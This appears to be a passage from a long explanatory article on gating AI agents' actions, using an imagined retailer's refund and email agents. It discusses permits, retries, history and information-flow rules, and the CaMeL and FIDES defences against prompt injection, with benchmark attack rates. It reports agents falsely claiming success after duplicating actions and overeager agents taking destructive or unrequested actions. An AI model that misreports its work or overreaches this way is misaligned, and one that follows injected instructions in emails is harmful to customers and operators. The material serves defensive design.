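| Recheck before paying | Stops the second refund if the first is already in the total | Both can pass the recheck before either enters the total |
| Lock the total | The second check waits until the first payment has finished | Refunds queue, and every program that changes the total must respect the lock |
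| Reserve the amount | Issuing the first permit reduces the remaining allowance from $100 to $20, so the second check fails | Unused permits tie up the allowance until they expire |
| Atomic execution at the provider | The provider checks the limit and pays in one indivisible step | The provider has to support the rule |

A reservation works best for the daily limit, because the retailer controls the number and can check and reduce it in a single database transaction. It works less well for facts that others can change. For example, the retailer cannot reserve the balance of an account from which its bank also collects fees. In such cases, the service receiving the request has to check the facts itself. A payment provider might accept an instruction such as "refund $40 only if nobody has refunded this order yet", then check the condition and make the payment in one step.

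Some services don't offer this. If Mailer checks a customer's address and the customer changes it a second later, an ordinary email system will still deliver to the old one. None of the four remedies closes that interval unless the retailer can also lock the address record until the email is sent. Otherwise, the retailer can only shorten the interval or put less sensitive information in the email.

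Waiting for a person's approval makes the interval much longer. Fernandez proves that the same requirement applies when the approval arrives. Fatmi's design meets it by adding the approval to the state and rerunning the decision function.

Fernandez, who works at a company called TraslaIA, also classifies existing products. Open Policy Agent and Cedar, two widely used policy engines, separate the decision from the execution, as does Amazon's access-control service. The only fully atomic system in his table is his own design, the Agent Control Protocol, which issues and consumes a token in step with its own ledger. By his account, though, a developer can meet the requirement with any policy engine by putting the policy check and the action inside one database transaction. His protocol's ledger does not by itself stop changes at an outside payment provider.

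### Retries and partial failure

Suppose the adapter sends the $40 payment and receives no reply. The provider may never have received the request, or it may have paid and its reply was lost. A single-use permit does not prevent a double payment, because Accounts would see the timeout, propose the refund again and obtain a new permit.

The order of the adapter's steps matters too. If it marks the permit as used and crashes before paying, the customer gets nothing. If it pays first and crashes before marking the permit, someone can use the permit again. Wu and colleagues require both steps to happen as one indivisible change, but the retailer's database and the provider's normally cannot commit together. *Agent libOS* (2026), which proposes an operating layer for agents, reviews systems with guarantees about outside effects and finds that each relies on a specific mechanism, such as operations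 that are safe to repeat. The proposed layer does not promise in general that an action will run exactly once.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents cope with lost replies and similar faults. Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes in a simulated environment with six services, including billing, email and software deployment. The simulator injected faults, then compared the agent's work with a ledger of what had happened.

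When the strongest models could immediately look up whether a request had succeeded, they repeated an action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first and retried only if necessary. But when the original request was still in transit, they checked, found nothing and sent it again, repeating the action in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was repeated in 74% of episodes.

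Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of a delayed request. Suppose the lamp refund times out. The request may be lost, or it may be in a queue and execute later. Until it executes, every query returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes a lost refund must eventually resend it, so if a queued request is delayed long enough, the agent will resend that too and pay twice. Waiting before resending is safe only if someone knows the longest possible delay, and few services publish one.

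The usual way to prevent duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result if the key arrives again. When every simulated service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of episodes and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried. When software attached the keys automatically, agents completed 99% of episodes with every action done exactly once.

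The retailer's adapter should therefore attach the key itself and base it on the customer's claim instead of the permit, so that a second permit for the same claim would carry the same key. Using the action's digest as the key is also risky, because Fatmi's gate treats two actions with the same digest as duplicates unless the policy says otherwise. If another customer ordered two $40 lamps and both arrived broken, the second refund would look like a repeat of the first unless the standard form included a claim number.

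Li's percentages come from episodes with deliberate faults, so they do not measure how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary work. Li works at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes one of the three commercial harnesses in the study, though the choice of harness made little difference to the results. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something, which is perhaps the most useful finding for an operator.

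If the provider does not accept keys, the retailer cannot add the missing protection itself. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a controller's saved copy of a request does not stop the service from carrying out the request twice. The adapter can instead mark the refund as uncertain and pass it to a person.

A task with several steps can also stop halfway, with the refund paid but no email sent, or the reverse. *Cordon* (2026) proposes holding back all outside effects until the whole task has passed its checks. The refund and Mailer's message that the money is on its way would both wait until then. But separate services handle the payment and the email after release, so one may still fail when the other succeeds.

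### Failing closed

A gate fails closed if it refuses an action whenever it cannot complete the check. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which defines a similar authorisation function, requires refusal if the agent's identity document is invalid, expired or suspended, or if the policy is unavailable. Fatmi adds crashes, timeouts and lost connections to these conditions. His prototype denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop.

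Refusing actions whenever the checker is down reduces availability. If the checker works 99.9% of the time, the retailer's gate will refuse about 10 of the day's 10,000 actions solely because the checker is down. If the gate also needs a policy store and a state database, each equally reliable and failing independently, the figure rises to about 30. A second copy of the checker helps, but only if both copies apply the same policy. Fatmi requires this, and says the gate must refuse or defer actions when its copies cannot agree.

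Most refunds can wait an hour, but if Accounts is trying to cancel a fraudulent payment before it settles, a refusal lets the loss go ahead. An attacker could also overload the gate on purpose, a threat Fatmi lists. The UT Austin lecture recommends an emergency route with stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards. It also recommends that a refusal include the reason, the current state and a corrected proposal, so that a person can deal with it quickly, and it warns against treating an approver's absence as approval.

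### Faramesh, the Command Gate and the Execution Grant profile

The three designs overlap, but their guarantees and the evidence for them differ.

| Design | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command Gate | No action runs if it is outside the finite set or the checker denies it | The checker is correct and every action passes through it | A theorem about the design |
| Faramesh | No action runs without a PERMIT for its standard form, and the same inputs give the same decision | The converter, checker and log are trustworthy, and tools obey the decision | Tests of a prototype on one workstation |
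| Execution Grant profile | A grant works once, for one exact action, while the policy, evidence and context stay the same | Inputs are trustworthy, only the gate controls the credential, and the adapter does what the grant describes | 49 conformance checks and 200 sets of simultaneous requests, on a reference program for transfers |

The profile by Wu and colleagues is a specification that developers could implement with their own software. It has two layers of policy. A root policy sets limits, and an operational policy may add restrictions but cannot remove any. For the retailer, the root policy might forbid refunds larger than the order, while a manager adjusts the daily total. The checker also refuses an action if any required evidence is invalid, missing, expired, unknown or in conflict with other evidence.

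Wu and colleagues tested the single-use rule by sending 32 simultaneous requests to use one grant. Exactly one request succeeded in each of 100 trials. In another 100 trials, they sent a request to use a grant and a request to revoke it at the same time, and every trial ended in a valid state. The program kept its grants in memory, so it did not have to coordinate with an outside provider. Wu and colleagues say that the results do not demonstrate readiness for production, and that several of their formal propositions follow directly from the conditions they wrote into the rules.

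Fatmi reports more measurements and makes bolder claims. The prototype took 2.2 milliseconds to make a typical decision, and 95% of decisions took 9.6 milliseconds or less, which is negligible for a business that processes an action every nine seconds. Every attempt to call a tool directly, call it through different software or reuse an old permit for a new action failed, with 10,000 attempts of each kind. None of a million duplicate requests caused an action to run twice.

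Another of Fatmi's figures is hard to reconcile with his description of the gate as "non-bypassable". He defines coverage as the share of execution attempts in which no action ran without a valid permit. With no deliberate bypass attempts, coverage was 99.93%. By that definition, seven of every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit, which would be seven actions a day for the retailer. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test software introduced.

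Fatmi has a commercial interest, as do Wu and colleagues. Fatmi works at Faramesh Labs and argues that companies need this kind of gate. Wu and colleagues work at Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology. Bhattarai and Vu are at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

A fourth proposal, *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), would move part of the check into hardware. A protected environment, such as a secure area of a processor, would approve each action, and a second component would verify the approval at the point where the action takes effect. Copying an approval would not be enough to use it. The document is an individual draft, not a standard, on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Das, who describes himself as an independent inventor, submitted it as work in progress, and it expires in March 2027.

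All these proofs are about designs. They can show that no refund runs without a permit if only the adapter holds the payment key, but not whether the retailer has also left the key on another server, in a staff account or in a forgotten configuration file. The retailer could look for signs of this by comparing every refund in the provider's records with the permits it has issued. A refund without a permit would mean that another route to the money exists.

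## Writing rules that take account of history and data origin

A permit ensures that the action that runs is the one the checker approved. Whether that approval was right depends on the policy, the written rules the checker applies. The simplest rules test one tool call at a time. They might let Accounts refund up to $200 without a signature and let Mailer email any address in the customer database.

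Rules like these are easy to write and test, but they miss harm done entirely through permitted steps. Suppose Mailer can also look up order records, because customers ask about their orders. It opens Anna's record and then emails Ben, another customer. The rules allow both calls, but if the email contains Anna's address and purchases, the retailer has disclosed them to a stranger. A filter could search outgoing text for addresses, but it would have trouble telling Anna's address from Ben's.

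To catch this, a rule needs information that the call doesn't contain, such as what the agent has already done, or where the data in the email came from and who may read it.

### Rules over a sequence of steps

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for rules that look at history:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including details such as its registered purpose. P is the path, the list of steps the agent has taken so far, and s* is the step it proposes next. Σ is the organisation's shared state, such as a record of which agents have opened which kinds of data. The output is the probability that the proposed step violates the rule. An ordinary permission list is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

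One of their example rules blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless P contains a person's approval. Another gives any step that sends data outside a graded score, which is the highest sensitivity level of the data opened so far divided by the top level of the scale. If Anna's record is at level 3 of 4, every later external email scores 0.75. A rule for an information barrier, such as the one between a bank's advisers and its traders, also needs Σ, because another agent may have taken the relevant step.

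Rereading a long path before every step would be slow, so the software can keep a few running values instead, such as the highest sensitivity level and the number of steps.

When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their outputs:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Depending on v, the gate lets the step through, pauses for a correction or a person's approval, or ends the task. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a long list of mild concerns can stop a step that no single rule would have stopped. For example, ten rules that each return 0.05 give a v of about 0.40. The formula gives a true probability only if the possible violations are statistically independent, which is unlikely for rules about similar risks.

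The proposal is conceptual, and Kaptein and Khan report no experiment. Both are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product serves as the reference implementation. The product uses the scores as indications of severity. Turning them into real probabilities would take many records of agent runs in which someone has marked the violations.

Kaptein and colleagues expect the large majority of history rules to be yes-or-no thresholds, which are simpler than the formula suggests. Developers can write them in a small rule language. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to test and an enforcement action. For the retailer, a proposed refund could trigger a rule that checks whether total refunds on the order would exceed $200 and, if so, requests a signature. The language also lets a rule respond by having the agent examine itself, which is a much weaker control because the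 model under suspicion does the checking.

A rule can also refer to the result of a sequence of actions instead of its steps. For example, an agent might copy a confidential document into an archive, create a link to the archive and email the link. A rule that forbids any action after which an outsider can read the document would cover this sequence, even if nobody had thought to put it on a list of forbidden sequences.

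One developer tried this in a pilot of 24 runs with simulated email, server, code-hosting and payment services. Four attacks and four similar but legitimate tasks each ran once under each of three policies. When the gate forwarded every call, all four attacks reached the forbidden outcome. When it checked each call separately, three attacks still reached it, and the model abandoned the fourth on its own. When the gate checked the state that each action would produce, it stopped all four. Every legitimate task finished under all three policies.

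The pilot used one model, and the same developer designed the attacks, the legitimate tasks and the rules. It therefore illustrates the idea but does not measure how well it would work against other attacks. The gate also needs accurate records. If they omit that the archive contains the document, the gate will treat the link as harmless.

### What a monitor can enforce

A gate cannot enforce some rules, however well they are written. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out the limits for any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break the policy. Many gates instead let the program continue with a different step, but this does not let them enforce any more policies.

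An enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs that might have happened.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program opens a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send stops the program. A limit on total refunds works the same way, with a running sum as the state. A check on the state that an action would produce also works this way, because that state summarizes the history.

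A promise that every eligible customer will eventually receive a refund is not a safety property. However long Anna has waited, the refund could still come, so no finite run proves a violation. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a seller. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property, but the monitor still cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. Other researchers later proved that monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies outside Schneider's class. The retailer could, for example, have ordinary software pay overdue refunds.

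Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose Mailer reads Anna's record and then writes to Ben, "Your parcel will be late." This discloses something about Anna only if a different record would have led to a different message, and a single run cannot show that. A monitor can therefore only enforce a stricter rule, which prevents the leak but also blocks some harmless runs. For example, a ban on sending emails after reading a record would stop Mailer from telling Anna about her own order.

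Schneider adds that the ban works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending, and some may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

### Labelling data and checking it at the outlet

Information-flow control is another way to enforce a stricter rule than the one really wanted, but it can block fewer harmless actions because it follows the data instead of the order of steps. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how it works for agents:

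1. Label the inputs. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. The retailer's order table is trusted, while a customer's email is untrusted, because anyone could have written it. Anna's record has the readers {Anna, staff}.
2. Propagate the labels. Data made from several sources takes the most restrictive combination of their labels, written with the symbol ⊔. Anything based on both trusted and untrusted text is untrusted, so T ⊔ U = U. A note based on Anna's and Ben's records is open only to readers on both lists, so {Anna, staff} ⊔ {Ben, staff} = {staff}.
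3. Check the labels at the outlet, which for an agent is the tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if trusted data led to it. A message may go out only if all its recipients are on the list of readers for its contents.

The four sequences below show how label rules differ from single-call and history rules. The single-call rule allows refunds up to $200 and emails to any customer. The history rule forbids the agent from sending emails after it opens a customer record, and requires a signature once total refunds on an order exceed $200. The label rule requires that an email's recipients be allowed to read its contents, and that the amount and card for a refund come from the retailer's records.

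| Sequence | Single-call rule | History rule | Label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailer opens Anna's record and emails Anna a summary of her order | Allows it | Blocks a legitimate email | Allows it |
| Mailer opens Anna's record and emails its contents to Ben | Misses the disclosure | Blocks the email | Blocks the email |
| Accounts pays $150 on a $300 order, then another $150 on the same order | Misses the breach of the limit | Requires a signature for the second payment | Misses the breach of the limit |
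| Accounts reads a claim and refunds $40 to a card number given in the email | Misses the diversion | Misses the diversion | Blocks the refund |

No single rule gets all four right, but the retailer can get them all right by combining the running total from the history rule with the label rule.

The last row assumes that the software can identify which parts of the refund request came from the email. With an ordinary agent it can't, because the model reads the email along with everything else, and nobody can reliably trace which parts of its input affected its output. By default, the output takes the combined label of everything the model has read. Once Accounts has read one customer's email, everything it proposes is untrusted, and under the rule for consequential actions it couldn't pay any refunds. CaMeL and FIDES avoid much of this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model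 that plans.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues developed CaMeL in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans and has access to tools, and a second, quarantined model without tool access reads untrusted text.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the system works. The planning model receives only the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. The planning model never reads the answer.

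Suppose a support manager asks for a refund on the claim in the latest email. The planning model could write a program that does the following:

1. Fetch the email.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the order number.
3. Look up that order.
4. Refund the price of the damaged item to the card in the order record.

The model writes these steps before anyone opens the email. A hostile sentence in the email cannot add a step, because the program already exists and the quarantined model has no tools.

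Even with the models separated, the email can still affect the values in the program, for instance by leading the quarantined model to return somebody else's order number. CaMeL therefore also attaches two tags to every value, one recording its sources and the other recording who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". The retailer's policy could require that an order number taken from an email match an order placed by the email's sender.

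Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tasks that contain instructions planted by attackers. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which examines CaMeL in multi-agent systems, reports that in the original evaluation CaMeL was substantially more secure than filtering the agent's tools or marking untrusted text in the prompt, at a "comparatively modest utility cost".

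*AutoDojo* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. An undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, and attacks with fixed wording succeeded 50.4% of the time. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded less than 7% of the time in all results.

The result depends heavily on the policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions, and found a success rate of 49.1% with no defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's separation alone, 23.1% with ordinary data-flow policies and 0% with strict ones. For this kind of attack, separating the models roughly halved the success rate, and adding ordinary policies lowered it by only another 1.9 percentage points.

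CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a competing defence, found it significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, partly because the planning model has to write a whole program where an ordinary agent would just name a tool. A more basic limitation is that the plan cannot change in response to what the tools return. If the customer's email asks for a replacement lamp instead of a refund, the planning model never receives that information.

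### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. The software compares the label of every tool result with the label of the conversation so far. If the result is no more restricted than the conversation, the model reads it as usual. If it is more restricted, the software stores it and shows the model only a variable name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents.

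In the refund system, the model would see the order record, but with a variable in place of the customer's message. To learn what the message contains, the model can either open the variable or ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. Opening the variable makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy blocks payments from then on.

FIDES records the type of an answer as part of its label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, a choice from a list carries a little more, and free text can carry any amount. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but refuse untrusted free text. For example, the answer to "Does this customer report a damaged item?" is enough to decide whether to continue with a refund. An attacker who controls that answer can choose only yes or no, but choosing yes can still let a false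 claim succeed.

Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare FIDES with a basic planner, an ordinary agent that reads everything. They ran the tests with GPT-4o and with attacks designed with knowledge of the agent's tools. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either.

These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged AgentDojo to have scored wrongly. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The researchers excluded attacks whose action the policy had blocked or permitted, and attacks that changed only the text of an output. Attacks that change only text can still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary.

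The checks alone stopped the attacks, so the benefit of hiding data is that the agent can complete more tasks with the checks in place. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
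| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

If the four groups of tasks count equally, the undefended agent completed 84% of them, the basic planner with checks 42%, and FIDES with checks 50%. FIDES recovered some of the tasks the basic planner lost, but stopping every attack still meant losing about a third of all tasks. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at using the variables.

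Some of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is what a prompt injection would have it do. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on data the agent has to read first. This is true of 5% of the workspace tasks, where FIDES lost least compared with the undefended agent.

The perfect security score is less informative than it looks, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, and a retailer can't know in advance which fields attackers will target. Correct labels also don't guarantee sensible decisions. In one task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description from the model because it was untrusted. The model judged a transaction suspicious only because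 the amount was large, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the model had read only trusted data.

FIDES also does not control what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions, a gap that Schneider's result would lead one to expect. It controls only direct flows, in which data passes from a source into a message. If Mailer sends a certain form letter only to customers whose records contain a fraud warning, the letter reveals the warning even though it contains no text from the record. Preventing this entirely would mean forbidding nearly every visible action after the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

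### Making the planner aware of the rules

CaMeL and FIDES do not show their planning models the policies, so the models sometimes break them unnecessarily. In one Slack task, the model requested a list of channels it did not need, and the untrusted reply blocked the rest of its work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES. Prudentia gives the model the labels on its data and the rules for each tool, and requires the model to give a reason before it opens a variable.

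A person can also endorse a piece of untrusted data at the model's request, and the data then counts as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential action, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the person has to read the email carefully, because endorsing it would also make any hidden instructions trusted.

Without human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES on AgentDojo. It also reduced the number of human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. Kolluri and colleagues counted these interventions in runs without attacks and assumed that the person always approved.

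They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to label-based defences. It compares a defended agent that must finish without human help with an undefended one that can act without restriction, whereas real products ask a person before most consequential actions. When measured by the number of approvals needed, even basic label tracking did better, cutting requests by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. The argument is convincing for a retailer that would otherwise have someone approve every refund, but less so for one that has already decided to allow small refunds without approval.

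CaMeLoT verifies CaMeL's plans before they run, which is possible because each plan is a program. It uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Schneider's limits apply only to mechanisms that monitor a program during a run, not to analysis of the whole program, so CaMeLoT can also check whether a required step will eventually happen.

### Gaps in the policy

All these systems enforce the policy they are given. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about what this means for a guarantee. Its algebra combines the policies of different parts of an organisation into one. The combined policy keeps the stricter security profile and the smaller budget, allows only the tools and data that both policies allow, and includes every requirement for approval or evidence from either.

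The retailer's company policy might allow lookups, refunds and emails, while the support team's policy allows only lookups and refunds and requires approval. An agent under both policies can then do lookups and refunds with approval. Tripathi and colleagues prove that combining policies never loosens either one, and that the result is no stricter than the two together require. This avoids the problem with Kaptein's formula, in which many small scores add up to a refusal.

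Another theorem shows that the gate admits every action that satisfies the encoded policy and its risk limit, and no others. Tripathi and colleagues add that this is "not a claim that the encoded policy is complete". If no rule covers emailing one customer's record to another customer, the gate permits it without contradicting the theorem.

The facts that the gate receives can also be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues separate the two kinds of error:

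Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(facts wrong) + Pr(unsafe action allowed | facts right)

Their proofs cover only the last term. If the retailer's software mislabels the data behind one action in 1,000, no guarantee covers ten of the day's 10,000 actions, however good the rules are. In their own evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8% of the events that violated policy and completed 86.9% of tasks.

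Writing a policy with few gaps takes several kinds of knowledge. At the retailer, finance staff can set the refund limits, but only an engineer who knows Mailer's tools can list every way it could send data. Whoever is responsible for customer records has to decide who may read them. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of templates, such as "this type of action needs approval above this sensitivity level", so that compliance staff can fill in the values without programming.

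A language model could draft rules from the retailer's written refund policy. The checker would apply them as consistently as rules written by a person, so the model's unpredictability would affect the draft and not each decision. But the draft could omit the same cases as the policy, and it could contain errors that a reviewer overlooks because the text reads well. The model should not read customer emails while drafting, since a hostile email could then influence the rules.

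The retailer can test a rule before relying on it, whoever wrote it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules in a mode that logs what they would have blocked without blocking anything. This is good at finding rules that are too strict, because every false alarm appears in the log. It is worse at finding missing rules, which produce no log entries, so someone also has to check ordinary runs for harm that no rule flagged.

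Labels that are too broad also cause false alarms. Treating a whole email as untrusted is simplest, but mail servers can often authenticate the sender's address, so the retailer could trust that field and distrust only the message. Separate labels for each field take more work to set up, but they let Accounts match a claim to a customer without opening the message.

Even precise labels become more restrictive as data mixes. Suppose a supervisor asks for a note comparing Anna's and Ben's complaints, and the agent later reuses one sentence from it in a reply to Anna. The sentence may concern only her, but it is labeled {staff}, so the gate blocks the reply. Somebody has to be able to lift such a restriction. Kolluri and colleagues have a person approve the individual message rather than lift the restriction on the data in general, because whether a disclosure is appropriate usually depends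 on the situation.

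## When a person or a second model must approve

Some decisions are hard to write into a policy in advance because they require weighing each case, which a reviewer can do and a fixed rule can't. The retailer's records don't show whether a $4,000 sofa arrived with a torn cover, for example, but a person can look at the photographs and call the courier. A decision may also depend on what somebody meant. A support manager who types "sort out Anna's order" may or may not want it cancelled.

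A reviewer is a poor substitute for a rule when a rule can decide the request. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 1,215 access requests that ordinary policy engines had already decided. The best model agreed with the engines on 99.1% of the requests. The worst agreed on 69.4% and approved 261 of the 448 requests it should have refused.

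### What the reviewer needs to see

An approver who reads only the text of a command can't always tell what it will do, which is the same difficulty a tool gateway has with reconcile.py. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard command for clearing old build files. Depending on a file in the project, the command removes either the build folder alone or the source code and its history.

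The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command in the workspace without a network connection, and records what happens. A short report lists the changed files, the attempted connections, the output and any credentials the command read. A language model compares this report with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

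The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command destroyed a protected file. Each task had a counterpart with the same request and command but harmless code.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
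| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions made the approver stop more harm, but only observation let it distinguish the dangerous tasks from their twins. None of the tests included an attacker trying to fool Caper.

Caper cannot take back anything that leaves the workspace, so the retailer could not try out a payment this way. But a refund request already states most of its effect, and software can add the rest from the retailer's records. For the sofa refund, the approver should see the amount, the card, any earlier refunds on the order, and the customer's own message and photographs, not just Reader's summary. The request should state whether the bank can recall the money. It should also identify whose authority Accounts is using because, as Jing and colleagues point out, a refund may be allowed under an active delegation and forbidden once somebody revokes that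 delegation.

The approver also needs to know what else the approval causes or permits. Approving the refund might close the claim and trigger an email from Mailer. With coding agents, the larger risk is a standing permission. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules covered every command starting with "python", which permits almost anything because Python can run any program.

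An approval should instead cover one exact action, like the permits described earlier. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a reviewer in its Codex agent, describes such an override. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that action for one retry, which the reviewer still checks.

### People as reviewers

Claude Code originally asked for permission before most changes and commands. Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. It attributes this largely to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them closely.

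A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because most requests may deserve approval. If 10 of the retailer's 10,000 daily actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of the actions. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual actions, which suggests they read plans more carefully. But a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, so users would probably reject plans more often even if they read both equally carefully.

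Planting a dangerous request is a better test of attention. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of the decline could reflect testers who click through quickly, since they reach 50 prompts sooner. The testers were also working on a project that was not their own, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated replacement. Even so, the low rejection rate is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% figure.

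One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that an operating-system sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use, because the agent had to ask only when it needed to leave the sandbox. If the remaining 16% of prompts include all the dangerous actions, those actions make up about six times as large a share of what the reviewer sees.

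Experienced users often supervise the agent's work as it runs instead of approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. This suits code, where a developer can usually reverse a bad edit, but not refunds, because interrupting Accounts after a payment does not recover the money.

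Both kinds of supervision need somebody who understands the work. Anthropic relied on approval prompts in Claude Code because most of its users are developers who can read a shell command. Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic concluded that its users should not have to judge such commands, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead. The retailer's support manager, who can assess a torn sofa, is likewise a poor judge of a script like reconcile.py. The script should go to an engineer, and if no engineer is on duty, the gate should refuse it until one is.

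### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces most approval prompts. Reading files and editing them within the project need no review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. It blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. The second reasons step by step about whatever the first has flagged. This lowers the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raises the share of overeager actions missed to the 17% mentioned earlier.

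The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own action, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier can't check where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

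The 0.4% comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, but the 17% comes from about nine misses in only 52 real cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but then treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

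Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. One was to cancel "my stale job" on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions and blocked 20% of the safe ones. Over a third of the actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode does not review. It missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did review and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say these results do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their test puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side far more often than ordinary work does.

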